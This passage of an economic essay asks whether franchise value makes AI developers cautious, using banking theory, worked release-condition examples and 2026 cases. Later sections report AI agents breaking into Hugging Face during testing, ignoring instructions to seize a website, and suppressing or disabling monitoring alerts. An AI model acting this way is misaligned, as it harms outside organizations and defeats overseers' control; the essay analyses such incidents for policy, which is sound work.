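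Competition can change the decision by raising the gain from release or by lowering the developer's franchise value. The $500 billion developer releases its model if a rival is about to launch a similar one and the gain from going first rises to $6 billion. It also releases the model if the gain stays at $2 billion but a price war cuts its franchise value to $150 billion.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer's franchise value can be very large compared with its current profits. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a $1 trillion public company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports $131 billion in cash and third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which implies an operating profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter. Subtracting the cash from the company's market value leaves roughly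 $870 billion that depends on its staying in business. On these figures, owners should be willing to give up a quarter's operating profit to avoid a 0.3 percent chance of losing the company.

This is a good reason to take the argument seriously, but a quarter's profit may greatly understate the cost of waiting. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent that quarter, yet Mowshowitz still considers the quarter disappointing, partly because the company's models had fallen behind in practical quality. A developer that releases late can lose a few months of sales, plus years of business from customers who switch to a rival.

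### When two developers can watch each other

A developer that would prefer to wait may still fear that a rival will go ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention. Their model is the closest formal counterpart to the release condition, although it concerns the speed of development rather than a single release.

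Each firm chooses how fast to develop and can change its speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits, whichever of them caused it. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety does.

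Suppose safety advances at half the full speed of AI development. Developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, and a rival doing the same subtracts 20. Profits then grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both pace themselves to match safety. In the simplest version of the model, the danger is the same however far ahead of safety the leader gets. Applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to these invented numbers gives the following results for two equally advanced firms that start level with safety.

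| Annual risk of disaster once ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | Racing only |
| 10 to 20 percent | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20 percent | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower threshold is the 10 points of growth that the firms give up by pacing together. The upper one is the 20 points that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Between the two, each firm would rather do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pacing or racing. For instance, with an annual risk of 15 percent and owners who discount future profits at 25 percent a year, each firm is worth 6.7 times its current annual profit if both pace and only 5 times if both race, yet they can still get stuck racing.

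The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so their restraint doesn't depend on goodwill. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. Pacing is also easier when safety research advances faster. More patient owners make it easier too, if the danger grows as the leader gets further ahead. Pacing is harder when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, because the firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In the AGI model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, firms choose once and cannot respond to each other, so neither can reward the other for slowing down.

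The model offers less support for the idea that a higher valuation makes a developer more careful. Doubling both firms' profits would change nothing, because it would double both the reward for racing and the loss from a disaster. Similarly, under the release condition, a developer with $10 billion to gain and $500 billion to lose makes the same choice as one with $2 billion to gain and $100 billion to lose. A more valuable developer is more careful only if its franchise value has grown faster than the gain from an early release.

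An established leader might gain less from launching a new model than a challenger would, even though the leader has more to lose. The leader's new model partly replaces sales of its own older models, whereas a challenger's mostly takes sales from other companies.

### Who argues that caution pays

Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that developers in a concentrated market might take more account of accidents and misuse, because they would feel less pressure to deploy quickly and cut safety research. In the release condition, less pressure means a smaller G. Vipra and Korinek preferred a responsible monopolist to breakneck competition, but they warned that a few highly profitable companies could also afford to build more powerful, and so potentially more dangerous, models sooner.

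The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that concern for reputation could encourage caution, and developers make a more optimistic version of this argument. In The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, Amodei was asked whether safety and revenue are in tension and answered, "It's actually really good for business to be safe." She had also mentioned Anthropic's decision to delay its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns, but she acknowledged that it was uncomfortable to make customers wait for a model they wanted.

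In a sales document for business customers, Anthropic promises that its safety measures will mean fewer public relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of regulatory fines. There is some outside evidence that safety attracts customers. When Anthropic was worth $183 billion, Kahn reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business.

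*Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains why such customers might pay for caution. A hospital has to answer to its patients, a bank to its regulator and a ministry to parliament. They can adopt an AI system quickly only if they can defend the decisions they make with it, so they should prefer a developer that can show who checked the system and who could have stopped its release. Developers are rewarded for this only if buyers, insurers and owners ask about those checks and act on the answers. Otherwise, the first developer to invest in better oversight pays for it and gets nothing in return.

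A company has an interest in telling customers that its product is safe, and most of the benefits in Anthropic's document go to the customer. A business will pay to avoid its own downtime, but it has less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers. Trout similarly argues that fierce competition should produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, while developers neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes.

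Even when customers value safety, the developer may not receive the full benefit of providing it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses that build products on it. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position, although they also sell directly to the public.

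Customers who pay for safety give developers a reason for restraint that is separate from franchise value. They reduce the gain from releasing early, and if they pay enough, waiting is more profitable even for a developer with no franchise to protect. Competition for these customers could make developers more careful, whereas the competition-fragility view predicts that competition leads them to take more risks. Evidence that customers pay for safety therefore supports optimism about developers, but it doesn't show that market power makes them cautious.

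A stock market listing might restrain an AI developer more like franchise value restrains a bank. Anthropic presented its listing as a step toward mitigating the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). In principle, a listing puts a public price on franchise value every trading day, so managers would quickly see it fall if investors learned of a danger. But this would restrain managers only if investors could recognize a dangerous release before it did harm. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

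### What the argument needs

A valuable franchise gives a developer a reason to wait only if it expects the franchise to still be there afterwards. High training costs may keep out newcomers, but they do less to protect a developer from rivals that have already paid them. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, and is not willing to slow development on its own. A company that believes this would see waiting as a risk to its franchise too.

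Restraint can endanger a franchise in other ways. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then designated it a national security risk. As Nolan reports, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The release condition assumes that care protects the business, but here Anthropic put some of its business at risk by refusing to relax restrictions.

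For franchise value to encourage restraint, the people who decide on a release must also care about long-run profits. Suppose a developer can expect to earn $25 billion a year indefinitely. Owners who discount future profits at 5 percent a year value the franchise at $500 billion and would wait in the example above. A manager who discounts them at 25 percent, perhaps because they plan to leave soon, values it at only $100 billion and would release.

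Founders who expect to stay in control may think longer term. Mowshowitz concludes that a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). This requirement gives managers a reason for caution besides future profits, so any restraint it produces would not be evidence that franchise value reduces risk-taking.

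Finally, the argument requires that a disaster would end the business. A developer that can apologize, pay a fine and keep its customers still has most of its franchise value. *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. The argument is therefore more convincing for a sudden disaster clearly traceable to one company's model than for damage that builds up slowly across many people.

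## The case that the mechanism fails or reverses for AI developers

When a bank fails, its depositors or their insurer lose money and its owners lose the franchise, so owners who want to keep the franchise must also avoid harming outsiders. These two losses are less closely linked at an AI company. If criminals used a newly released model to shut down a group of hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear the loss, but the developer would still have its customers and could still pay its bills.

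### Harm that leaves the company standing

The forfeiture share is the expected fraction of its franchise value that a firm loses after causing serious harm. For the failed bank in the standard model, it is 1. To add it to the release condition, let p be the chance that an early release causes serious harm, whether or not the company survives, and let f be the forfeiture share. The developer waits if

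G ≤ p × f × V

The table uses the earlier example, in which a developer with a $500 billion franchise would gain $2 billion from an early release that has a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong.

| Forfeiture share | Owners' expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | Wait |
| 40% | $2 billion | Indifferent |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | Release |

With a share of 10 percent, the franchise would have to be worth $2 trillion before the developer had reason to wait.

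The share can be this low even if the public is fairly unforgiving. Suppose investigators have a 50 percent chance of tracing the harm to the model and, if they do, there is a 50 percent chance that courts, regulators or customers hold the developer responsible. If the company loses 40 percent of its value when both happen, the forfeiture share is 10 percent. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes similar obstacles for people who rely on AI for legal help: providers often limit their liability by contract, and proving causation and fault is technically difficult and expensive. Third parties have signed no such contract, but they may find it even harder to discover which model, if any, harmed them.

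One reply is that the forfeiture share was never 1 for banks either. Regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open in the 1980s, and the theory may still explain some of their behavior. A developer could also lose a great deal without losing in court. Trout points to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, after which public and regulatory backlash badly damaged the industry's profits in the United States and Japan. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. If an AI disaster had similar consequences, the forfeiture share could easily exceed 40 percent.

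However, a backlash of this kind also hurts companies that did nothing wrong, which weakens their reason to be careful. The earlier developer's $25 billion a year, discounted at 5 percent, makes its franchise worth $500 billion. A 5 percent chance each year that a rival's accident ends the business for everyone would cut that value to $250 billion. With a forfeiture share of 60 percent, the expected loss from releasing early would then fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, so a developer that would have waited now releases.

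American nuclear operators dealt with this problem by policing one another. They set up an institute that inspects plants, and an operator must belong to it to buy coverage from the industry's own insurer. But they did this only after Three Mile Island, even though a 1975 law had already made every operator share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Trout takes this as a sign that a shared financial stake may not be enough alone.

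The same history suggests that companies can also protect a franchise by concealing damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. An AI developer can likewise lower its expected loss by preventing harm or by making harm harder to trace, and concealment may be cheaper.

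### The most that owners can lose

Even if a disaster always destroyed the company, its owners could lose no more than the company is worth, but the harm to everyone else could exceed that. In the next table, the chance of disaster is still 1 percent, and the owners lose the whole $500 billion franchise if one happens.

| Harm to outsiders in a disaster | Outsiders' expected loss | Owners' expected loss |
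|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion |

In the last row, owners would accept the risk for a gain of $6 billion, although it costs outsiders $50 billion on average. They would also have no financial reason to make a disaster smaller, because they would lose the company whatever its size. Better emergency controls that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save outsiders $40 billion on average.

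Making the developer pay damages does not solve this, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for strict but capped liability for AI catastrophes, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. Trout points out that a company's ability to pay already limits its liability in practice, so a cap would not necessarily encourage more recklessness.

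In the later paper, Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest technology companies could pay it, but many AI start-ups could not have in 2025. Some have grown a great deal since, and Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover it several times over. A $5 trillion disaster would cost more than four times the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, which is about $1.1 trillion. This surplus is the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay out.

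Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favors making developers buy catastrophe cover. An insurer that correctly judged the risk in the example would charge about $0.2 billion for $20 billion of cover. The early release would then cost the owners an expected $5.2 billion instead of $5 billion, still far below the outsiders' $50 billion. The insurer might do more good by inspecting the developer or refusing to cover it, and Trout expects much of the benefit to come this way.

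The best reply to the ceiling on owners' losses is that owners who would bear only part of the harm will still avoid it if they expect to lose more than they would gain. With $2 billion to gain and $5 billion to lose, the developer waits whether the potential harm is $500 billion or $5 trillion. Precautions against smaller disasters may also prevent larger ones if both have the same causes.

The mechanism works when a developer is choosing between releasing and waiting, and the temptation to release is modest. It works less well when the developer is deciding how much to spend on safety. The owners in the example would pay at most $5 billion to remove the danger completely, but removing it would be worth up to $55 billion to owners and outsiders together.

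Trout doubts that the limit on what owners can lose is the main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because they are racing for a market they expect to be enormous.

### A franchise still to be won

A bank's franchise consists largely of customers it already has, while much of an AI developer's value may come from customers it hopes to win. Trout reports that in 2025 investors valued Anthropic at about 30 times its latest annual revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times. Releasing a model early may endanger a franchise of this kind, but it may also help the developer win the customers the franchise depends on.

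Suppose the gain from an early release is a fixed fraction s of the franchise. The release condition becomes

s × V ≤ p × f × V, or s ≤ p × f

A more valuable franchise does not make a developer more cautious if the gain from releasing early grows in proportion to the franchise's value. Suppose early release carries a risk, somewhere between 0.4 and 2 percent, of a disaster that would destroy the company. A developer that would gain 0.4 percent of its franchise value by releasing early waits, and one that would gain 2 percent releases. Their choices are the same whether the franchise is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion.

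A developer's position in the race still matters. Suppose one company will eventually win the whole market, and an early release carries a 1 percent chance of putting the developer out of the race. Whatever the market is worth, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning should release early only if doing so raises its chance by more than about 0.8 percentage points, while a challenger with a 10 percent chance needs a gain of only about 0.1 points.

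A richer market can make developers less careful if it attracts more of them. Suppose it costs $50 billion to compete, and companies keep entering until their expected winnings just cover that cost. A market worth $500 billion then supports ten equal contenders, and one worth $1 trillion supports twenty. Each of the twenty has a 5 percent chance of winning, compared with 10 percent for each of the ten, so it would release early for about half the advantage.

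More contenders also make it more likely that somebody misjudges the danger. Each developer decides using its own estimate of p. If the true chance of disaster is 1 percent but a developer believes it is 0.3 percent, the owners of a $500 billion franchise see an expected loss of only $1.5 billion and accept the $2 billion gain. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. Trout notes that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risks. Even a founder who wants to benefit everyone can be wrong about whether a model is safe.

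The reply to the prize argument is that the gain from releasing early need not grow with the franchise. If an early release adds only a few months of sales, the gain depends on the developer's current revenue, while the franchise includes many years of profits. The companies are also maturing. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was worth about 15 times its annualized revenue, which suggests that its value depends less on profits expected far in the future than it did in 2025.

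Franchise value is most likely to restrain a developer when it comes from an advantage that the developer can't gain by racing. If customers rarely switch developers, each one brings in years of profit, which gives a developer more to lose but also more to gain from rushing to win customers first. A franchise based on low running costs is different, because releasing a model two months early doesn't make it cheaper to run. American banks once had another kind of franchise that was hard to win by taking risks, because the law kept competitors out of their territory.

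### Expecting a rescue

An implicit guarantee directly lowers the share of franchise value that a developer would forfeit if it failed, and a government is more likely to save a developer on which much of the economy depends. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how that dependence could arise. A few companies supply most general-purpose AI, so a fault in one widely used model could disrupt finance, healthcare and other critical sectors at the same time.

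Suppose the forfeiture share without a rescue is 50 percent, so the owners expect to lose $2.5 billion by releasing early. They wait, because releasing early would gain them only $2 billion. But they release early if they believe there is more than a 20 percent chance that the government would fully protect them.

The prospect of rescue can reverse the usual effect of market power, giving a company less reason to be careful as its market power grows. Suppose a merger doubles the franchise to $1 trillion. Without any prospect of rescue, the owners' expected loss would double to $5 billion. But if the merged company is so important that its owners see a 70 percent chance of rescue, their expected loss is $1.5 billion, less than before the merger.

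Politicians have sent mixed signals about how they would treat a developer in trouble. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump was enthusiastic about a partnership between the government and AI companies. A month later, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) noted reports that OpenAI had offered the government a stake, though Anthropic apparently had not. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump might take stakes in both but had also threatened penalties over rogue AI agents. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money if the developer failed, so it would have another reason to rescue the company and perhaps a reason to punish it lightly.

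Others want to rule out a rescue in advance. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject a publicly funded bailout under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for help if the AI boom collapses. Both mainly address a financial crash, not a disaster caused by a model. The public would probably have less sympathy for a company whose own product had caused the emergency. Trout similarly argues that the more someone expects an AI accident to provoke a backlash, the less they should expect a bailout.

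A government rescue can also keep a developer's models running while leaving its shareholders with nothing, in which case the forfeiture share is still 1. The prospect of a rescue gives owners less reason for caution only if they expect to keep something.

But help can take less obvious forms than a bailout. Trout includes emergency services, relief for victims, cheap loans and government contracts that help an important industry recover. These can spare a developer some of the cost of a disaster. Trout looks briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and concludes that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency response.

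### What protected banks have done

If the expectation of rescue makes companies reckless, banks with more government protection should take more risk. Pernell and Jung (2024) tested this in *Rethinking moral hazard* with data on American banks from 1994 to 2015, and found that protection was more often associated with less risk-taking than with more.

Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reports that banks that relied more on insured deposits generally took less risk or about the same amount. Banks with more than $100 billion in assets, which the government would be more likely to rescue, borrowed less relative to their size, held more regulatory capital and made fewer imprudent loans. They also held far more derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, partly because many small banks are too small to trade them.

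The sociologists Pernell and Jung think banks take excessive risks because they are under pressure to make profits. Insured deposits are cheap and stable, so a bank with plenty of them is under less pressure. This is close to the franchise-value argument, because cheap deposits are one source of a bank's future profits. Their study shows only an association, though, and protected banks may be more careful because regulators watch them more closely.

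Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, found that distressed American banks reduced both their borrowing and their measurable risks in 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014, even though such banks should have the strongest reason to gamble. Gan, by contrast, found that Texas thrifts took bigger risks after the property crash. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that franchise value, regulation and managers' own incentives can all counter the temptation to gamble. Their result is an average, so a minority of banks may still have gambled.

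Falasconi (2026) provides evidence on the other side, estimating how likely investors thought bank bailouts were before and after the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. After the act, investors thought bailouts were less likely, and banks demanded higher returns for holding risky assets and retreated from those markets. Falasconi attributes about half of the rise in required returns to lower bailout expectations and half to tighter regulation. The estimate depends on a model because nobody can observe the probability of a bailout directly.

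These studies do not justify assuming that an implicit guarantee would make AI developers reckless, but Pernell and Jung's more reassuring explanation may not apply to developers either. Deposit insurance lowers a bank's costs every day, whereas an implicit guarantee helps a developer only after a disaster, unless lenders already charge the developer less because they expect a rescue. The guarantee would therefore do little to relieve competitive pressure. A long-term government contract would be a closer counterpart to insured deposits because it provides steady income whatever rivals do.

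*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests imposing obligations that grow with a company's importance to society, a response that does not require knowing how strong the effect is. It also suggests supporting new competitors, so that society depends less on any one developer. That would make a rescue less likely, but if the prize argument is right, it could also intensify the race.

### Competition among the businesses that use a model

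In the competition-stability view, competition between banks makes their borrowers safer. Developers have no borrowers, but many of their customers are businesses that build products on their models and choose how much care to take. Tsoy's model of one provider and several competing businesses covers cases such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency may face a fine or damage to its reputation, neither of which falls directly on the provider.

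The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates a fee with each business.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to match demand.

A business's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the business collects, and n is the provider's amount, including a small baseline. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the provider's general data are for this business. The larger β is, the faster accident costs fall as safety data increase. More safety data shrink the second term, the avoidable cost of accidents, but do not change a.

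A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Each business ignores the sales its rivals lose, so together they invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to moderately similar products, with accident costs that halve when safety data double. It leaves out the provider's training and sets the level that two competing businesses choose at 100.

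| Number of businesses | Safety data each business chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Market welfare is customers' benefits plus the industry's profit. By that standard, businesses invest too little in safety when two or five compete, and slightly too much when ten do. But the measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so it may not be a good guide to how much safety is enough.

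In every row, the businesses choose more safety than is best for industry profit. But each one chooses less safety as the number of businesses grows, because it sells less and has less to gain from lowering its costs. So Tsoy's result does not mean that adding competitors makes AI products safer.

The provider's safety training helps every business at once, but the provider benefits only through the share it can bargain for in fees. If it charges subscription fees and captures half of the benefit, and ρ is 0.5, it does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximize industry profit. As long as the businesses would do some training of their own in either case, they make up the difference, so the same level of safety costs more. If it would be best for the provider to do all the training, its underinvestment can leave the final product less safe.

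This only partly matches the banking theory. Boyd and de Nicoló studied competition between banks, which corresponds to competition between AI providers. When Tsoy extends the model to several providers, competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider also changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Making the provider liable for additional harm can increase safety investment, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which tends to reduce that investment.

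Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and models less serious errors, which become predictably less frequent as safety training increases. The model also assumes that no company drives its competitors out of the market, so it does not test what companies do when their survival is at stake.

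## Does harm to outsiders cost an AI developer its business?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Some of OpenAI's financial results from before and after the break-in are public, so the case gives a first, rough idea of the forfeiture share, the expected fraction of its franchise value that a developer loses after causing serious harm.

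### What the break-in cost OpenAI

OpenAI's business kept growing after it disclosed the break-in on July 21. Its revenue rose nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that growth had been slow in the first half of the year and sped up after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. Customers apparently cared more about the new model's capabilities than about the break-in.

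| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| End of September | Annualized revenue stands at $50 billion, up 77 percent in a year |
| October 1 | Press reports say OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion |
| November 6 | OpenAI reportedly raises $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| End of November | Annualized revenue still stands at $50 billion |

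(Annualized revenue is the current pace of sales extended over a full year.)

*Who Can Say No?* argues that business customers have the most reason to pay for caution. Sales to them more than doubled over the year to September, but most of that year had passed before the break-in, and a large company may need months to replace a supplier.

OpenAI's valuation is the best place to look for a loss from the break-in. If the break-in explained the whole gap between $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion, it would have cost OpenAI about 11 percent of its value. But OpenAI was seeking the higher figure more than two months after disclosing the break-in, so investors already knew about it. The new information in October was about revenue. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported revenue of nearly $70 billion a year, and the Financial Times then reported a net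 figure of $50 billion. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) likewise points to a gap between OpenAI's account of its growth and investors' willingness to invest.

Revenue then stopped growing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. It does not attribute the shortfall to the break-in, and the timing fits that explanation poorly, since sales grew quickly in the first two months after the disclosure and stalled later. Even if the break-in caused the whole shortfall, the shortfall were permanent and profits fell in proportion, the forfeiture share would be about 20 percent, half the share that made the developer in the earlier example indifferent between waiting and releasing.

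These figures could still hide a real loss. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so its value more than quadrupled in 20 months. The break-in could have cost OpenAI 5 percent of its value, over $60 billion, without showing up in a before-and-after comparison. A comparison with a similar developer that had no incident would be better, but Anthropic had one too. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Anthropic's Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing quickly.

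Both companies had incidents, which may have protected each of them from losing customers to the other. A customer who worries about rogue agents gains little by moving to another developer with the same problem.

The harm was also small compared with the AI disasters people worry about. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), the head of Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power and complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI takes in $100 million in about 18 hours. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer can survive a contained incident with little damage to its business, but weak evidence about what would happen if its model shut down a power grid.

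The break-in happened during testing, and the release condition leaves out any harm that testing does. A developer that delays a release to test for longer may still harm outsiders, unless it also pays for secure places to test.

OpenAI apparently had a warning. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. If the first incident cost OpenAI very little, its owners had little financial reason to pay to prevent a second, although the two months between them may have been too short to fix the problem.

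### When the victims are customers

OpenAI also faces claims about harm to its own users. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states were already suing over ChatGPT. The states say it hurts children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI said in October that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

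These lawsuits might explain the flat revenue in October and November at least as well as the break-in does, since they concern the product people pay for. But no direct evidence supports either explanation, and a strong new model from a competitor could also have kept revenue flat.

There are clearer signs that customers act when their own interests are at risk. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes large companies limiting their use of AI models for fear of exposing their intellectual property. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that more companies are considering open models, which they can run themselves, because they want guaranteed control of their data. Neither article establishes how much revenue developers lost. Still, a developer that leaks its customers' secrets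 probably loses more franchise value than one that does equal harm to outsiders.

### What the lawsuits could take

In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. It wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

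California's suit is more threatening because the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is challenging how OpenAI operates in general. Bonta calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state claims that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

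Giving up profits may cost a developer less than it sounds. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024, and a report that the company's own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. A company that is still losing money could argue that its risky practices have not yet produced a profit. An order to change how OpenAI develops models could hurt the company much more, because the change might slow it down while its competitors carry on.

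Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both, and also accuses the company of lacking transparency. A developer whose disclosures are used against it in court might publish less, much as the nuclear companies preferred to settle after Three Mile Island. Courts could counter this by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

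In Europe, it is unclear whether the law applies. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. Among other things, it had asked whether the incidents had affected any organization based in the EU.

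The EU's AI Act exempts research, which may cover both companies' incidents because their agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, the law would be weakest at that stage, when a developer knows least about its model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first real test of the rules, so there is no earlier decision to go by.

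### How large the fines are

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or up to €15 million if those sales are below €500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The Act counts worldwide sales in the previous financial year, which can be far below current sales for companies that grow this fast. OpenAI projected sales of $13 billion for 2025, about a quarter of its current annualized revenue of $50 billion. The table compares these amounts, and the request from Hugging Face, with that revenue and with OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion.

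| Cost to OpenAI | Amount | Share of valuation | Time to take it in as revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.00008% | 10 minutes |
| Hugging Face's request | $100 million | 0.008% | 18 hours |
| AI Act maximum, on projected 2025 sales | $390 million | 0.03% | 3 days |
| AI Act maximum, on current annualized revenue | $1.5 billion | 0.12% | 11 days |

Even the largest of these fines would take about an eighth of 1 percent of OpenAI's value. But a fine can still matter, depending on what triggers it. The developer in the earlier example would gain $2 billion from an early release with a 1 percent chance of serious harm. If the Commission fines it $1.5 billion only after harm occurs, the owners' expected loss rises by $15 million. If the Commission instead always detects and fines the decision to skip a proper risk assessment, whether or not harm occurs, the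 gain from releasing early falls to $0.5 billion. At a forfeiture share of 10 percent, that equals the owners' expected loss of franchise value, so a slightly larger fine would make them wait.

The same fine is a hundred times more effective in the second case because owners cannot rely on luck to avoid it. California's challenge to OpenAI's general practices will have the same advantage if it succeeds. But this approach requires a regulator who can recognize inadequate testing when nothing has gone wrong, and the bank regulators in Hellmann and colleagues' model could not reliably do the equivalent.

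The AI Act also allows the Commission to restrict a model's access to the European market. If Europe accounted for a fifth of a $1.25 trillion company's future profits, permanent exclusion would cost it $250 billion, more than 160 times the largest fine in the table. Exclusion is much more like the loss of a bank charter than a fine is, but it is also harder to impose, because European businesses that depend on the model would lose it too.

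### Nineteen days without two models

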